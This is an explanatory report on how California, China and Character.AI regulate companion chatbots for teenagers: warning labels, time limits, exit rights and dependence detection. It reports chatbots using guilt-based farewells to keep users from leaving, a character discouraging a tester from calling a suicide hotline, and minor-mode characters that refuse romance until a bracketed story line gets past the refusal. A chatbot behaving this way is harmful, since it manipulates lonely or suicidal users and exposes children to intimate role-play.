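A court would probably find the label "This is an AI" factual and uncontroversial, because it describes a particular product, anyone can check it, and nobody seriously disputes it. There is also some support for treating the label as commercial speech. Minnesota's brief cites a March 2026 federal ruling in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The court treated that disclosure as commercial speech because it helped people decide whether to use a service. The label's weakness, as with the reminders, is that nearly everyone already knows the chatbot is an AI.

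"This product may harm your mental health" is much harder to defend. An operator could cite the OpenAI and MIT trial and the smaller Replika trial, neither of which showed that chatbots cause loneliness, and the disagreement would seem to be a good-faith scientific dispute. The state could more easily defend "Some studies have linked heavier chatbot use to loneliness", which is accurate, but parents would have to guess what to make of it.

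A court may reject a health warning even if it considers the warning commercial speech. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit treated Texas's health warnings for pornography sites as commercial speech but kept them blocked. Chatbot operators could also try Martínez's argument that the service itself is expressive. It is less clear how far that argument applies to them, because Martínez relied on platforms' choices about which human posts to show, whereas a companion chatbot generates its own replies.

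SB 243's suitability notice falls between the two sample labels. "Suitable" is a judgement, so an operator could call it an opinion. But the qualifiers "may" and "some" leave very little to dispute.

### Do labels change what people do?

A label can fail because people don't notice it, don't believe it, or believe it but don't change their behavior. AB 56 mainly addresses the first problem, since a teenager can hardly miss a warning that covers most of the screen for half a minute. SB 243 has no provision to ensure that users see its notice.

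The strongest evidence that labels can change behaviour comes from cigarette warnings. In a 2016 trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Noel Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to have either picture warnings or text-only warnings on their packs for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

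Those are worthwhile gains for a cheap measure, and random assignment makes it likely that the pictures caused them. However, the labels in SB 243, AB 56 and Minnesota's guidelines are all text, so they resemble the version that did worse. Because the trial compared pictures only with text, it cannot show whether text labels help at all.

A chatbot label may also be less effective than a cigarette label because the right response is less clear. Smokers generally know that quitting is safest, but a teenager told that chatbots may not suit some minors won't know whether to stop, cut down or avoid certain conversations. Minnesota's February labels did suggest a response.

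No comparable trial of a health label on a companion chatbot seems to exist. The nearest evidence is the persuasion experiment discussed earlier, in which disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive. But that result concerns opinions on public policy, not hours of use or emotional dependence.

AB 56 could produce better evidence if courts uphold it. Because platforms can drop the warning for users over 17, researchers could compare how much time people spend online just before and just after they turn 18. They would need the platforms' data and have to account for anything else that changes at that age.

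### The case for a label anyway

Supporters can justify a label even if it does not work very well, because the burden is so small. Minnesota emphasises in its brief that platforms can choose the font, size and colour, and that users can dismiss the label by acknowledging it. An adult who likes a companion chatbot could dismiss a warning in the same way and lose only a second or two. Removing the chatbot from everyone at risk would protect more people if the chatbot is harmful, but would do far more damage if it isn't.

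A label can also be useful without persuading anyone to log off. SAVE (2026), a suicide-prevention group that campaigned for Minnesota's law, values the law partly because it connects people to a crisis line. Someone in trouble might use the line whether or not social media caused the trouble.

Supporters also hope to reach parents. In his 2024 appeal, Murthy cited a survey of Latino parents in which 76% said that a Surgeon General's warning would prompt them to limit or monitor their children's social media use. Such answers are weak evidence of how parents will act. A warning inside an app also mostly reaches the child who opens it. A notice on the app store page, where a parent approves the download, would be more likely to reach parents.

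Because a warning label costs little, a company may treat it as a substitute for making the product safer. AB 56 partly guards against this by barring a platform from using its warning as a defence when sued for failing to warn of a danger. SB 243 preserves operators' duties under other laws but has no equivalent rule for its suitability notice, so an operator sued over a teenager's death could argue that the notice had warned the family.

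## One hour a session, two hours a day: California's Adam's Law

Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119) limits how long California's teenagers can use a companion chatbot, and they cannot change the limits themselves, whereas they could ignore the break reminder they got under SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 along with 12 other bills on children's safety, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Lawmakers named SB 1119 Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT.

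### Four settings that only a parent can change

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must give them four default settings:

- a limit of one hour on "a single continuous usage session with a companion chatbot"
- a limit of two hours a day on time spent chatting with all the companion chatbots that the operator controls
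- no push notifications
- no "persistent conversational memory", so the chatbot cannot draw on earlier conversations in later ones

Only a parent or legal guardian can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. They can adjust each setting or block a child under 16 from the chatbot altogether. If no parent or guardian links an account, the settings stay locked, which is hard on teenagers whose parents take no interest. The rule is odder still for emancipated minors, who are legally independent of their parents. The law does not count their parents as parents for this purpose, so on a literal reading nobody can unlock their settings.

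The limits may also apply to adults. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the settings to everyone, and can lift them only for people it actually knows to be adults.

The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can save a conversation and pick it up later, as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also seems to let operators leave memory on by default for this age group if they have effective controls to stop memory from weakening their safety measures.

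For younger teenagers, the loss of memory between conversations could change the product more than the time limits. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over many interactions, which is difficult if it can't remember earlier conversations. The law exempts information that identifies a user or applies their preferences, so the chatbot might still have a 14-year-old's name and preferred tone, but it would have no record that she fell out with her best friend yesterday.

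In the bill's 25 June version, the one-hour limit applied to "a single conversation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A teenager might have escaped that limit by opening a new chat. The new wording, "single continuous usage session", closes this loophole because someone who opens a new chat is still using the service. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only two amendments after the June version, on 17 and 28 August, so the wording changed in one of those.

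Lawmakers also replaced the June rules on memory and notifications. Those rules would have required operators to delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory, and to block notifications only at certain times, which TechNet gave as midnight to 6 a.m. and school hours. The final law turns notifications off at all hours.

### A 15-year-old with two chatbots

Like the reminder laws, the new wording does not specify how long a pause must be to end a session. Suppose a 15-year-old chats on a companion app from 4:00 to 4:50 p.m. and from 5:00 to 5:50, then comes back at 6:00. How the operator treats the ten-minute pauses determines when she first reaches the session limit.

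| How the operator treats a ten-minute pause | When the session limit first stops her |
|---|---|
| The pause ends the session | Never |
| The session continues and the pause counts towards the hour | 5:00 |
| The session continues but only active minutes count | 5:10 |

The law doesn't specify how long she must then wait before starting again, either. If the operator lets her back in after a minute, the session limit is little more than an enforced break reminder, but an hour's wait could keep her off the chatbot until dinner.

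The daily limit is firmer because it doesn't depend on how the operator counts sessions. The operator must stop her after two hours of chatting, which would be at 6:20 in the first row of the table. But the operator could still count the time she spends reading a long reply as "chatting", or only the time she spends typing or talking. "Day" could mean a calendar day, which would let her chat for two hours just before midnight and two more just after.

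At 6:20 she can open a second company's chatbot and use it for another two hours. If she takes the same pauses, she finishes at 8:40 after four hours of chatting, without exceeding either company's limits. The law does not require the two companies to share information about her use, and there are good privacy reasons not to require it. A combined limit would be easier to enforce on the phone itself. California is already making operating systems send apps a signal of the user's age range, so lawmakers could ask operating systems to add up time across chatbots too.

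The session limit is also ambiguous for platforms that offer many characters. The daily limit covers all of an operator's chatbots together, but the session limit applies to a session with "a companion chatbot". An operator could argue that a teenager who switches from a simulated boyfriend to a simulated mentor has started a new session. A court might well reject that argument, since it would make the one-hour limit almost pointless, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out.

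### Six months without a reminder

Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Those rules also required operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The old protections appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin on 1 July. The repeal has no start date, and GovBuddy explains that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date or contain an urgency clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the bill as non-urgent, and the final text contains no urgency clause.

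This looks like an accident. TechNet had complained that operators would face two different reminder rules for the same teenager, and the Assembly privacy committee suggested in July that the bill's author might align them. Lawmakers seem to have removed the overlap without checking the dates.

The gap may have little practical effect on reminders, because operators that already show them have little reason to remove them for half a year. The lapse in the rule on sexually explicit material is more worrying, although other laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material still apply. A separate bill, SB 300, would have strengthened that rule, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). SB 243's rules for users of all ages, including the crisis protocol and the suitability notice, remain in force after the repeal. The legislature could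 close the gap with an urgency bill early in 2027. Such a bill needs a two-thirds majority, which SB 1119 won easily.

From July, operators must remind children that they are talking to AI "periodically during extended interactions". The law doesn't define "periodically" or "extended". The default limit of one hour a session should keep a child from ever reaching three hours, so the child will see the new notice only if operators treat something shorter than an hour as extended. If a parent lifts the limit, no fixed interval applies to the reminders.

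The new law restores a requirement that lawmakers had cut from SB 243. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. Researchers found manipulative goodbyes in most of the companion apps they audited, and these would probably conflict with the requirement.

### No exception for a child in crisis

Neither time limit has an exception for emergencies. Suppose that 58 minutes into a session, a 16-year-old tells a chatbot she wants to die. The law's crisis protocol requires the operator to refer her to a crisis service, but the session limit would still end the conversation two minutes later.

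An operator could probably satisfy both rules by displaying a helpline on the locked screen. To keep the conversation going until the user reached a person, it would have to argue that its duty to provide "timely in-service support" overrides the time limit. That reading is sensible, but a cautious company may not want to test it in court.

Lawmakers could have avoided the problem by allowing a short extension while the operator connects a child to help. An unlimited exception would be riskier, because teenagers would soon learn that mentioning suicide gets them more time, and operators would find it harder to tell who was in danger.

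### From a veto to a signature

The law exists because Newsom rejected a tougher bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which the legislature passed in 2025. It would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions with them. The Senate had already narrowed the bill to the worst behaviour, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but the technology industry still objected. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) that the bill would keep adolescents from using many chatbots.

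Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He called the interactions AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" but feared the bill could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely and promised to work on another bill the following year.

His worry was reasonable. Developers cannot fully predict what a language model will produce, and a determined user can often get it to produce something harmful. If the law requires that a chatbot not be foreseeably capable of a harmful reply, an operator's safest course is to exclude children. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent such replies. Operators can still exclude children, and some may decide that this is cheaper than complying.

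Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan saw the veto as a victory for industry lobbying. Soon afterward, OpenAI announced it would allow erotica for verified adults. In her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), she accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then each proposed a California ballot measure. They merged the two in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reports. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would require age assurance, give parents control over children's use and prohibit manipulation through emotional dependency.

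A coalition of other advocates published an open letter in March against OpenAI "writing its own regulations", and the advocacy group Children Now later described the ballot measure as full of loopholes and hard to enforce. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), five trade groups complained that ballot proposals would have limited the legislature's role. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, but lawmakers built on its framework in SB 1119 and a nearly identical Assembly bill.

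The Chamber's coalition praised SB 1119 for keeping chatbots available to young people, but opposed it unless lawmakers made changes. It argued that California should first see how SB 243 worked, and that many of the new requirements were prescriptive but unclear. It complained that the bill didn't define "periodically." Lawmakers made other concessions, such as dropping punitive damages, but never defined "periodically."

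TechNet's objection to the time limits themselves is harder to dismiss. California's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include general assistants, so the same two-hour daily limit could apply to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork and a 13-year-old talking to a simulated best friend. TechNet also pointed out that the bill requires each operator to assess its product's risks, then imposes the same limits regardless of the results. A parent can raise the student's limit, but a student without a linked parent may have to switch to another company's chatbot to finish an essay.

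Some children's groups thought the bill did too little. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed it in April, and by July would support it only with amendments. The institute and a group called Parent Collective wanted language closer to AB 1064. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship with children".

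They got part of this. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of them or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. But the law does not forbid simulated friendship, and whether it should is the main disagreement behind the time limits. A daily allowance makes sense for something acceptable in moderation. People who think no child should have an artificial friend will not see two hours a day with one as a safeguard.

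The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Adam Raine's parents, who hold ChatGPT responsible for his death, called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

OpenAI supported it too. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, told Newsom that the bill was a strong framework but that its implementation would provide "opportunities to improve key provisions". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had contacted Newsom before the bill passed. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly the week before, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the text.

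### Is session length the right thing to limit?

Neither committee analysis cites a study to explain why the session limit is one hour rather than thirty minutes or three hours. The most relevant evidence raises doubts about using session length at all.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Participants described in their own words what dependence on a chatbot meant, then rated how dependent they felt. The researchers compared the 74 who agreed they were dependent with the other 216.

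Of the survey's four measures of time, how often people used chatbots correlated most strongly with feeling dependent, at 0.53. The typical dependent participant used them several times a day, and the typical non-dependent participant several times a week. Change in use was second, at 0.35. Dependent participants tended to report that their use had "increased a lot", and the others that it had "increased a little". The correlation for session length was only 0.17, and the median answer was the same in both groups.

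If the same pattern holds for younger teenagers, the session limit will often stop the wrong ones. A teenager who opens a chatbot thirty times a day for three minutes each time spends an hour and a half on it without reaching either limit, while one who spends 75 minutes on a Saturday writing a fantasy story with it gets cut off.

But the study is weaker evidence against the limit than it seems from those numbers. Participants often described dependence as constant, habitual use. Since frequent use was part of what they meant by dependence, they would be likely to report using a chatbot more often when they felt dependent.

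The participants were also describing a different problem from the one California's lawmakers had in mind. Most relied on general assistants for schoolwork, decisions and everyday questions, and only five of the dependent participants reported companionship-related uses. In both groups, the median rating for the statement "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible. Teenagers who talk to a simulated partner late at night may show a different pattern.

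Long sessions also seem to have been rare. The median answer on session length was 2 on a seven-point scale, so the survey probably included few people whom a one-hour limit would affect. The correlation of 0.17 would pass the usual test of statistical significance on its own, but Milton and colleagues rightly set a stricter threshold because they ran 80 such tests. They do not think their findings justify immediate changes in policy, and suggest only that lawmakers may want to consider frequency in future.

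The daily limit has slightly better support. The OpenAI and MIT trial linked longer daily use to greater dependence, though this too was only a correlation among fairly light users.

Some less prominent parts of Adam's Law fit the survey's findings better than the session limit does. Turning off notifications and barring suggestions that a child needs to come back often each remove a prompt to return. The law also targets excessive praise and flattery. Of the 15 design features in the survey, only validation of the user's thoughts and feelings clearly distinguished the two groups. Dependent participants reported that it somewhat increased their use.

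A cap on visits would be crude, because a quick spelling question would count as much as an hour of confiding. Operators could instead watch for a sharp rise in how often a teenager returns, and use that to decide when to show a reminder or suggest that a parent tighten the limits. They could do this by counting visits, without reading anything the teenager wrote.

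## China's rules on emotional AI services

China bars operators from offering minors a virtual partner or relative, whereas Adam's Law limits teenagers' time with companion chatbots. China also requires operators to let users, including adults, end a conversation without obstruction, and to warn them if they show signs of emotional dependence.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence and information security among the risks that had grown as these services spread. *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (Dong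 and Wang, 2026) cites reports from June 2025 that chat apps including Zhumengdao had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrists.

The authorities also want the industry to grow. Guo (2026) reports in *New Rules on AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services Take Effect* that the Measures encourage operators to expand into childcare and companionship for older people. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Guo that the rules would push companies away from maximising immersion and towards healthier products with clear boundaries.

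### Which services count

The Measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide "continuing" emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research only if these involve no such interaction, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa Partners' *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (2026). Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Anthropomorphic AI*, treat "continuing" as the key word. On their reading, the rules mainly target long-term companionship and do not cover a single chat with a customer service bot.

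Unlike New York, China does not exempt a product designed and marketed mainly as a work assistant if it also provides continuing emotional interaction. The Measures could therefore cover a general assistant that someone confides in every night, but they don't specify whether one user's habits are enough to make the whole product subject to the rules.

Dong and Wang complain that "emotional interaction" is too vague. They would look at whether the system keeps up an exchange with the same person, adapts to that person's history, goes beyond the task to offer comfort, and exists mainly to build a relationship. But the definition they propose covers only services that have a lasting emotional relationship as their "main function or feature". That would be clearer, but it would let the makers of general assistants avoid the rules in much the same way as New York's law does.

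Dong and Wang also object that the Measures don't distinguish between a company that runs a companion app and one that supplies the underlying model. A supplier may not know that an app has turned its model into a virtual girlfriend. They would hold a supplier responsible for that use only if it knew or should have known about it.

### What changed after the draft

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published for comment on 27 December 2025 was tougher on operators in several ways, but not all.

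| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| User clearly states an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the operator contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The operator intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact; no human takeover |
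| Emotional dependence | The operator assesses users' emotions and how dependent they are | The operator warns users when it finds signs of dependence |
| Pop-up reminder that the content is AI-generated | At first use, at each new login, or on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence |
| Two hours of continuous use | A pop-up tells the user to pause | A message tells the user to keep an eye on the time |
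| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other services need consent for under-14s |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives or other specific people close to them | Guidance and prominent risk warnings |
| Fines | No amounts given | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could place significant new burdens on companies. Requiring human takeover would have been among the heaviest, because operators would have needed trained staff on duty day and night. It would also have put a stranger into an intimate conversation without warning. Operators can still have staff take over conversations, but they are no longer required to.

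Under the final text, when a user shows extreme emotions, the operator must generate calming messages that encourage the person to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly at risk, or the user is suffering a major financial loss, the operator must also step in with practical help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft required operators to contact someone about financial harm only when the user was an older person.

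Operators need contact details to make that call, and the Measures require them to ask users for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. In *On the Eve of New Rules for Anthropomorphic AI*, He Xin (2026) tested ten Chinese companion apps for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily just before the rules took effect. Most required only a code sent to a phone, and some didn't require an account at all, so their operators would have had no guardian or emergency contact to call.

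The contact could also be the wrong person. A teenager who becomes suicidal because of a violent father may have listed him as her guardian, and the Measures include no exception for this. Adults might also hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot if they expect the operator to tell their family.

### Who gets the two-hour notice?

Article 18 of the final text requires operators to remind all users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. This duty is confused with another in the same paragraph, which requires a prominent reminder that the content is AI-generated when an operator finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both as duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation the two-hour requirement has no such condition. The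 Chinese text of the draft put the two-hour notice in a separate article, which also applied to all users.

A person who chats without a break from seven until midnight should therefore see a notice at nine and another at eleven. As in New York and California, the rules don't specify how long a break must be to restart the count. The notice no longer has to suggest a break, so it is weaker than the break reminder that California introduced for minors in SB 243.

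The reminder that the content is AI-generated may do little to prevent dependence. Duan and colleagues argue that people are much less likely to become dependent when they clearly know they are talking to a machine, but research on American reminders gives little support for this, because most users already know they are. The Measures also require the pop-up for people who already seem dependent, and these users may be the most likely to suffer the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo feared.

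### Detecting dependence

The Measures don't define dependence or specify how an operator should detect it. The least intrusive method is to record how long, how often and at what hours someone uses the service. Those records can show heavy use but not the reason for it. A nurse who chats at 4 a.m. after a late shift may look the same in them as someone who can't sleep without talking to a simulated partner.

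Users' messages offer better evidence. He Xin's testers told the apps that they never wanted to talk to other people again, only to the AI. Most apps encouraged them to stay in touch with family and friends, so their software could respond sensibly to at least one obvious sign. But a character on an app called talkmaker replied that it would keep the user company.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many users if dependence were rare. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 2% are dependent, and its detector identifies 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would identify 16,000 dependent users and wrongly flag 49,000 others, so about three out of four warnings would go to the wrong person. That may be acceptable if the warning is a pop-up that takes a second to close, but it would be a serious problem if the operator also restricted those users' access.

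The draft would have required operators to routinely assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text drops that duty and instead sets out what an operator must do when it "discovers" signs of dependence. It still requires operators to be able to warn of excessive dependence and identify risks to users' safety, so they can't comply by never checking for these problems. They must do this while protecting privacy, but the Measures don't explain how.

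A record of who is lonely, obsessed or suicidal is highly sensitive. Article 8 bars services from generating content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values". An operator that builds a system to search private conversations for distress could use much of it to search for political opinions.

The final text also weakens a limit on training. The draft required operators to get separate consent before training models on any user interaction data. The final version requires it only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. Duan and colleagues still expect that companies that train on user data unless users opt out will have to change their practice. An operator would also need separate consent to train a dependence detector on sensitive conversations.

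Dong and Wang argue that the Measures identify vulnerable people only by age and so overlook adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. They propose that operators assess users' risk before unlocking highly immersive features, and again when their behaviour changes. The assessments would use questionnaires, behaviour and any medical records that users choose to provide. Users could challenge the result and ask for a human review.

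This would help operators protect people whom an age check misses, but it would create a mental health record that would be dangerous if leaked or misused. Dong and Wang acknowledge the privacy risk and would prohibit commercial profiling. They also insist that a designated contact should not become a barrier to using the service. But their draft clause would require that contact's consent before an operator could provide emotional companionship to someone with a mental health problem, so an adult with depression could need a relative's permission.

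Some detection could happen without the operator seeing anything. In Legal Daily's *How “Mechanical Companions” Can Pass the Ethics and Safety Test* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li recommends that companion robots process data locally where possible and not upload it. A phone could count visits to a companion app and show a warning without reporting the count to the company. This would miss what a person confides to the chatbot, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for a pop-up warning.

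### The right to leave

Article 19 requires operators to offer an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave by clicking a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the operator must stop the service promptly and must not continue the interaction to keep the user from leaving. The draft applied this rule only to emotional companionship services, but the final text applies it to all services the Measures cover.

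The best evidence for such a rule comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School. They analysed 1,200 farewells to companion apps and found that the apps answered 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics, including making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

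The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people who have said goodbye have little reason to keep typing. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, so a company that looks only at how long people stay could mistake an irritated user for a happy one. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, which gives operators a commercial reason to avoid such tactics.

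A chatbot that answers "goodbye" with "You're leaving already?" seems to break the Chinese rule, because it continues the interaction after a request to leave. It is less clear whether "I should probably sleep soon" counts as such a request. If operators recognise only a fixed list of keywords, they could technically comply while their chatbots still press users who phrase a farewell differently to stay. Adam's Law may handle such cases better because it requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, but it protects only children.

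### Minors and older people

The ban on virtual partners and relatives applies to everyone under 18, and a parent can't waive it. It removes access to a type of relationship but not to the whole product. The Measures don't mention virtual friends, so it is unclear whether a simulated best friend counts as an "intimate relationship".

Operators must provide a minor mode for the services that minors can still use. The mode must include time limits and periodic reminders of reality, and it must let guardians block characters, cap spending, receive safety alerts and see a summary of the child's use. The Measures do not specify how long the time limit should be. The app Zhumengdao limits minors to 40 minutes a day and suggests resting every 15 minutes, according to Beijing Daily's *New “AI Companionship” Rules Take Effect* (2026). The 40-minute limit is a third of California's default daily limit.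 Another app, Xingye, locks minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

These settings protect only children whom the app recognises as minors. All ten apps in He Xin's test had a minor mode, but only two could verify a minor's identity, and none fully blocked intimate role-play. Several refused when asked directly to play a boyfriend, but the characters accepted the romance after testers added a line of story in brackets saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The apps checked each request without tracking where the conversation was going.

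In Zhumengdao's minor mode, a character called the "praise simulator" eventually agreed to be a tester's partner and told the tester to announce the relationship to everyone. Two days later, Beijing Daily listed the same character among the few the app offered to children aged 9 to 15.

He Xin's results predate the rules by a day, so they can't show whether the rules worked. Beijing Daily tested apps just after and found uneven changes. The app EVE admitted only adults and required real-name verification, while MoMood required verification from anyone who claimed to be over 18. Zhumengdao and another large app, Maoxiang, had added two-hour reminders. But new users could still start chatting on Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye without an immediate identity check.

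Maoxiang tried to infer users' ages from their conversations. One user received a warning about minors after mentioning "growing taller" and being 170 centimetres tall, but could close it and continue. Many adults are that height, and a 13-year-old could dismiss the warning just as easily.

Some young users reported that nothing had changed. One user who had identified as under 18 found that the characters they had talked to for a long time had disappeared from their profile. Others discussed borrowing a parent's identity card, a familiar way around China's limits on gaming. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told Beijing Daily that real-name checks are harder to evade but that some children will still get around them. He suggested occasional face scans for suspicious accounts, which would catch more children but require adults to hand over biometric data.

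By contrast, the final text loosened the draft's rules for older people. The draft would have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives, such as a widow's husband. The final text allows this, but operators must give older users guidance on healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help. The change gives older people more choice and fits the government's wish to promote AI companionship for an ageing population. It also leaves them more exposed to a simulated grandson who asks for money, though the Measures separately prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users into harmful decisions.

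### Closing a service, and the penalties

An operator that plans to close a service must tell users in advance, or publish a notice promptly if advance warning is impossible. The Measures set no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might be enough, even though losing a companion chatbot can cause grief.

Operators must also restrict functions or stop providing the service when they discover that it poses major safety risks. The draft rule instead applied when an operator found a major safety risk in a user, and required the operator to restrict or cut off that user and report the matter to the authorities. Under the draft, a user in crisis could have both lost a companion and come to the government's attention. The final text drops the duty to report.

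Regulators will learn about these risks mainly through safety assessments. An operator must submit one to them when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages and how the operator handles emergencies. This information would help researchers find out whether the safeguards work, but the Measures don't require operators to publish it.

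Regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws provide none, regulators can issue a warning, order changes and suspend new registrations. If an operator refuses to comply or the violation is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at about $30,000, an amount New York's daily penalties could reach in two days.

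Losing access to their users is a much greater threat to large operators. App stores must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

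## Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI removed open-ended chat for all users under 18 in November 2025, going further than either California or China requires. Families were already suing the company over harm to their children. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida.

### The Garcia case

Setzer died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on the platform. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn. In the suit, she also described the conversations as grooming and sexual abuse, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

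Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both men had worked at Google before starting the company and later went back (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the families in four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reports. The court papers don't disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death, or whether a warning or time limit might have prevented it.

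### Notices and filters

Character.AI tried milder safeguards first. Around the time of Garcia's suit, it announced more moderation, tighter controls on how minors used the chatbots, and better detection of conversations about self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. It then restricted romantic conversations for teenagers and added disclaimers reminding users that the characters weren't real. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* adds that all users would get a notice after an hour of chatting, and that mentions of suicide would bring up a helpline link. The company also planned to show parents how long their children spent on the platform and which characters they talked to most.

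The hourly notice came three times as often as the reminders New York later required. But what a character says can weaken the effect of a notice. Shortly after Garcia sued, the news site Futurism found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide, some of them advertised as skilled in "suicide prevention". Its writer Harrison Dupré recounts that one took offence when a tester wanted human help and discouraged the tester from contacting a hotline. Such discouragement makes a link to a helpline much less useful.

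### From two hours a day to none

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). "Open-ended" here means unconstrained conversation in which a chatbot answers and asks follow-up questions (BusinessGhana, *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*). Until the deadline, the company would limit minors to two hours of chat a day at first, then reduce that limit over the following weeks (Neowin, *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*).

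The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its earlier filters addressed a different worry. A filter can block a sexual reply, but it can't help a teenager who spends every evening talking to a character that never says anything objectionable.

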